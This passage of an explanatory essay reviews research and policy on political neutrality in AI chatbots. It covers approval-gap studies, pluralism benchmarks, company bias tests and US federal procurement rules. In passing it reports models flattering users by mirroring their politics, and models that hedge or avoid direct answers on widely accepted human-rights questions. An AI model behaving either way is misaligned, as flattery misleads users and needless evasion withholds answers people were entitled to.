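| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.67 |
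| Refuses to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The refusal has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the answer that presents both sides. The other four answers are all on the frontier because none of them is preferred to another by both groups. Of these four, the answer that presents both sides has the smallest gap, 0.01, and counts as neutral.

The researchers used approval as their standard because they think neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree. Partisans often see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, so an answer that only its author considers balanced may not keep that trust. Asking both sides also guards against token balance, since readers can mark down a weak version of their own case or a misleading version of their opponents'.

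### How readers rated balanced answers

For each of the 20 issues, the researchers used ten questions ranging from neutral to angry, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Five models gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also argued each side separately, then condensed the two arguments into a balanced answer with equal space for both. The researchers asked for about 150 words each time. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

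| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, taking the reader's side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, taking the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The researchers converted each reader's rating to a number, with 0.5 for neither agreeing nor disagreeing that they approved, 0.75 for agreeing and 1 for strongly agreeing. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating, not the share of people who approved. The paper's headline results are differences on this scale, with a gap of under 5% between the sides and a loss of under 10% compared with answers that agreed with the reader. The loss was 0.06, equivalent to about a quarter of readers lowering their rating by one step.

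Comparing balanced answers with default answers is more practical than comparing them with answers that take the user's side, because most users currently get the default. Replacing GPT-5.4's default answers with balanced ones would raise approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lower it by 0.03 on the liberal side. This fits Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's finding that instructing models to be neutral reduced perceived slant.

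Averages can hide large differences between issues. Grok's average gap was also only 0.01, because it pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others. It never gave the most neutral answer on any issue, while the balanced answers did on 12 of the 20. But on abortion, balanced answers scored 0.26 lower with conservatives than answers that took the conservative side, and on police funding they scored 0.14 lower with liberals than answers that took the liberal side. Some readers objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

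Readers also rated answers that agreed with their views almost exactly as fair as balanced ones. A company that tested its chatbot only on liberals could therefore conclude that a liberal answer was fair.

The experiment is good evidence that a single answer can satisfy both sides, but weaker evidence that people would choose such an answer. Participants were paid to read an answer to somebody else's question. A user who can compare two chatbots may prefer the more agreeable one even if she approves of both. Approval was correlated with trust and with willingness to use the AI again, but nobody followed up with participants to see whether balanced answers kept their trust or changed their opinions.

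### Two sides or many?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many reasonable views an answer includes. The Overton window is the range of views that a society considers reasonable, and an answer has Overton pluralism if it covers that range. The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions, vote on one another's statements and rate how well eight models' answers represented their own views. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

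The score for a question is the number of viewpoints the answer covers divided by the total number. The program found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covers only support for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and one mixed position (about 5%) scores 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants raises the same answer's score to 0.66.

Across 60 questions, the models averaged 0.39 on the simple measure and 0.48 on the weighted one. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524 on the weighted measure, higher than seven of the eight models. But scores for small groups are very uncertain, because each participant answered only three questions. That left about 60 people per question, of whom about three held the mixed position on gun control.

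Covering more views may make an answer seem less neutral. Models with higher Overton scores tended to have more perceived slant in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ratings (a correlation of −0.41 between pluralism and neutrality). With only seven models, chance could easily produce that correlation, but a real link is plausible because a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out every minority view.

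Adding a viewpoint improves an answer's Overton score, but it can lower approval if it annoys other readers or makes the answer long and tedious. If the answer were kept to 150 words, six viewpoints would get 25 words each, barely enough to state a position, let alone defend it.

### How AI companies test for balance

Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats users with opposing politics equally. It uses pairs of prompts, for example one asking for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and another asking for an argument for Republican healthcare policy. The model scores well if the two replies are equally helpful and well argued. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports these scores on 1,350 pairs: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

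A model can pass this test without giving any balanced answers. If it writes equally good speeches for a Democrat and a Republican, it has treated them equally, but neither has read the other's case. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in only 46% of its replies. Leaving them out is reasonable when people ask for a speech, but a high score does not show that a chatbot broadens anyone's views.

The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic used system prompts for Claude, Grok and Llama but not for GPT-5 or Gemini, and it found that these prompts can appreciably change the results. It also used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the replies. Reassuringly, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of pairs in a sample. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude was stricter when both sides had received helpful replies but one reply was better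 argued. In an update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%. With so many models scoring near the top, the test is no longer much help in identifying the most balanced one.

OpenAI's test checks each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without good reason. Penalizing replies that amplify the user's view can detect a kind of sycophancy that Anthropic's paired prompts can miss. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias on this test than OpenAI's earlier models.

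OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer programs. If one response in 50 were political, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.5%. The test also didn't cover slant that comes from web search.

Meta similarly wants Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues), but Llama 4 did worst in Anthropic's comparison. Brookings says company tests are too opaque for outsiders to judge and recommends a shared standard that third parties can apply. This criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions.

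### Why no answer is completely neutral

Jillian Fisher, who led the earlier experiment with deliberately biased models, thinks complete neutrality is impossible. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because even a moderate view is a political position. Refusing to answer helps whichever side is already stronger, so it isn't neutral either. If a chatbot won't discuss eviction law, the landlord can still ask his lawyer, but the tenant may have nobody else to ask. No one can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the chatbot developer's intentions are hidden.

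They conclude that developers should aim to make chatbots more neutral, not perfectly neutral, and describe eight ways to do this. These range from refusing political questions to presenting every reasonable view, labelling biased answers and encouraging many different models. Some of these methods conflict. For example, a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user's politics.

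The argument refutes any company's claim to have removed all bias, but it is a weak objection to balanced answers. GPT-5.4's balanced answers had an approval gap of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for its default answers. People can prefer the smaller gap without believing the balanced answers are perfectly neutral.

### When balance misleads

A more serious objection is that giving two sides equal space can make them seem equally credible. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and gets one paragraph for each side, she may conclude that scientists are divided. A direct answer would leave her better informed.

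Equal approval might not prevent this. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.90 with people who accept the science and 0.30 with those who don't, while a vague one scores 0.55 with both. If these are the only two answers, both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the vague one. Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by testing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect readers' objections to misleading arguments to push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Such objections seem least likely to help when one side sincerely believes something false.

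Most political questions combine facts and values. Evidence can help estimate how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, but whether higher pay for most workers would justify those losses is a question of values. A good answer could describe the evidence once, including any uncertainty, and then give the arguments on both sides of the choice. Anthropic similarly says it wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

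Models can also give balanced answers to too many questions. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers when they asked several models about statements based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave multiple viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Such answers could make widely accepted rights seem more controversial than they are.

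Someone must still decide which positions deserve a place in a balanced answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any list of acceptable views depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions by how many people support them. If an answer has room for four positions, any group that makes up at least a quarter of the population and broadly agrees would be entitled to representation. This takes the decision away from the company, but it would admit a popular falsehood. It could also exclude an unpopular truth, and that risk was Mill's first reason for tolerating dissent.

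### The US government's rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to MeriTalk, the order focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, which it described as suppressing or distorting facts.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance that December. Government Executive (2025) reports that models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. Developers must also not intentionally build in political judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

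In practice, the guidance mostly requires companies to document how they built, trained and modified their models. It does not ban any particular model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. It exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a way for staff to report violations. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff to include the principles in all new orders for language models. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

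The case for the rules is that taxpayers of every party fund these tools, and officials who rely on them should not receive advice with a hidden political slant. Requiring documentation also helps agencies find a slant in either direction. The rules apply only to federal purchases, so companies can still sell slanted chatbots to everyone else.

Brookings objects that the order promotes conservative values "guised as neutrality". The order's examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". This criticism is justified, because conservatives associate every item on that list with the left. A neutral rule would also have named some conservative ideas, or none. The two principles in the December guidance are worded more even-handedly, but their effect will depend on how agencies enforce them. An official could report a model for mentioning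 systemic racism in an accurate summary of research, and a company that wanted to keep its contract might then train the model to avoid the subject.

The rules could also affect the chatbots the public uses if companies maintain one model instead of a separate government version. Brookings tested the mainstream models before agencies had to apply the guidance, so its results can't show whether this has happened.

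### Would more kinds of model help?

Governments could encourage chatbots that differ from one another instead of making every chatbot balanced. Readers who consulted several might then see more viewpoints. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, a single model covered 39% of viewpoints on average, but all eight together covered 69%. Few people would read eight answers to one question, though, and those who did would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints.

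In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) studied what happens when models train on text that other models wrote. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small language models. Each model then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models for the next round of training. After each round, they tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

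The single model did best at first because it had the most training data. But it got worse as it kept retraining on its own errors, and over ten rounds the group of four did best. With larger models, the best group size rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with fresh human text reduced the damage but hardly changed the best group size.

The experiment shows that different models can correct one another's errors, but it is only indirect evidence about politics. The models were given random portions of an encyclopedia, not different political outlooks, and were far smaller than commercial chatbots. They also shared everything they wrote, which conservative and liberal chatbots would not do if each learned only from its own users.

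Counting companies can also exaggerate diversity. Hodel and West use a formula from ecology that gives the effective number of models:

*D* = exp(−Σ *w* ln *w*)

Here *w* is each model's share, and the formula sums *w* ln *w* over all models. In their experiment, four models had equal shares, so *D* was 4. If one chatbot instead had 75% of use and five others had 5% each, *D* would be only about 2.6. The true diversity would be even lower if the six chatbots gave similar answers.

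Hodel and West propose that governments require more openness about training, monitor how similar models are to one another, and subsidise unusual ones that serve particular communities. Monitoring seems the safest place to start, since it would show whether new models add different arguments. Subsidies would require officials to decide which outlooks to support. Stray and colleagues consider it essential to have several chatbots that both sides use and trust, though they don't think every chatbot should be neutral.

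### Personalised answers

Personalisation could give people variety without making them switch chatbots. Gârbacea argues that companies should train models on individual preferences rather than average ones. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks, though it did not measure fairness or political balance. She accepts that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, and proposes limits that would apply to every user.

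The risk depends on whether a chatbot adapts its style or its politics to each user. A farmer and a teacher who ask about tariffs could receive different examples and levels of detail but the same evidence and the same arguments for and against. If the chatbot also adopts each user's politics, they may learn different things about the same policy.

Matching users' politics would also raise approval only slightly, if GPT-5.4's one-sided answers, which readers rated just 0.06 higher than balanced ones, are a guide. The loss of viewpoint diversity could be larger. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions, and found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed a belief. People with the firmest opinions might therefore see the fewest objections to their views.

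### Can balanced answers stay varied?

A chatbot that gives everyone the same balanced answer may retain users from both parties, but millions of people could learn the same argument for each side. Rival or personalised chatbots would expose the public to more arguments, though liberals and conservatives might hear different ones.

A chatbot could partly avoid this choice by varying which arguments it gives while always representing both sides. Suppose there are ten good arguments for rent control and ten against, and each answer includes two from each side, chosen at random. Every reader gets a balanced answer, and each argument has about a 99% chance of reaching at least one of 20 readers. If those readers then discuss rent control, they will have different points to share.

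Nobody has yet tested this approach with the public, and it has drawbacks. Some readers would not see the strongest argument for their side and might reasonably consider the answer unfair. Outsiders would also need to examine many answers to the same question to check that the chatbot was balanced, because a single answer would show only a few of the arguments it uses.
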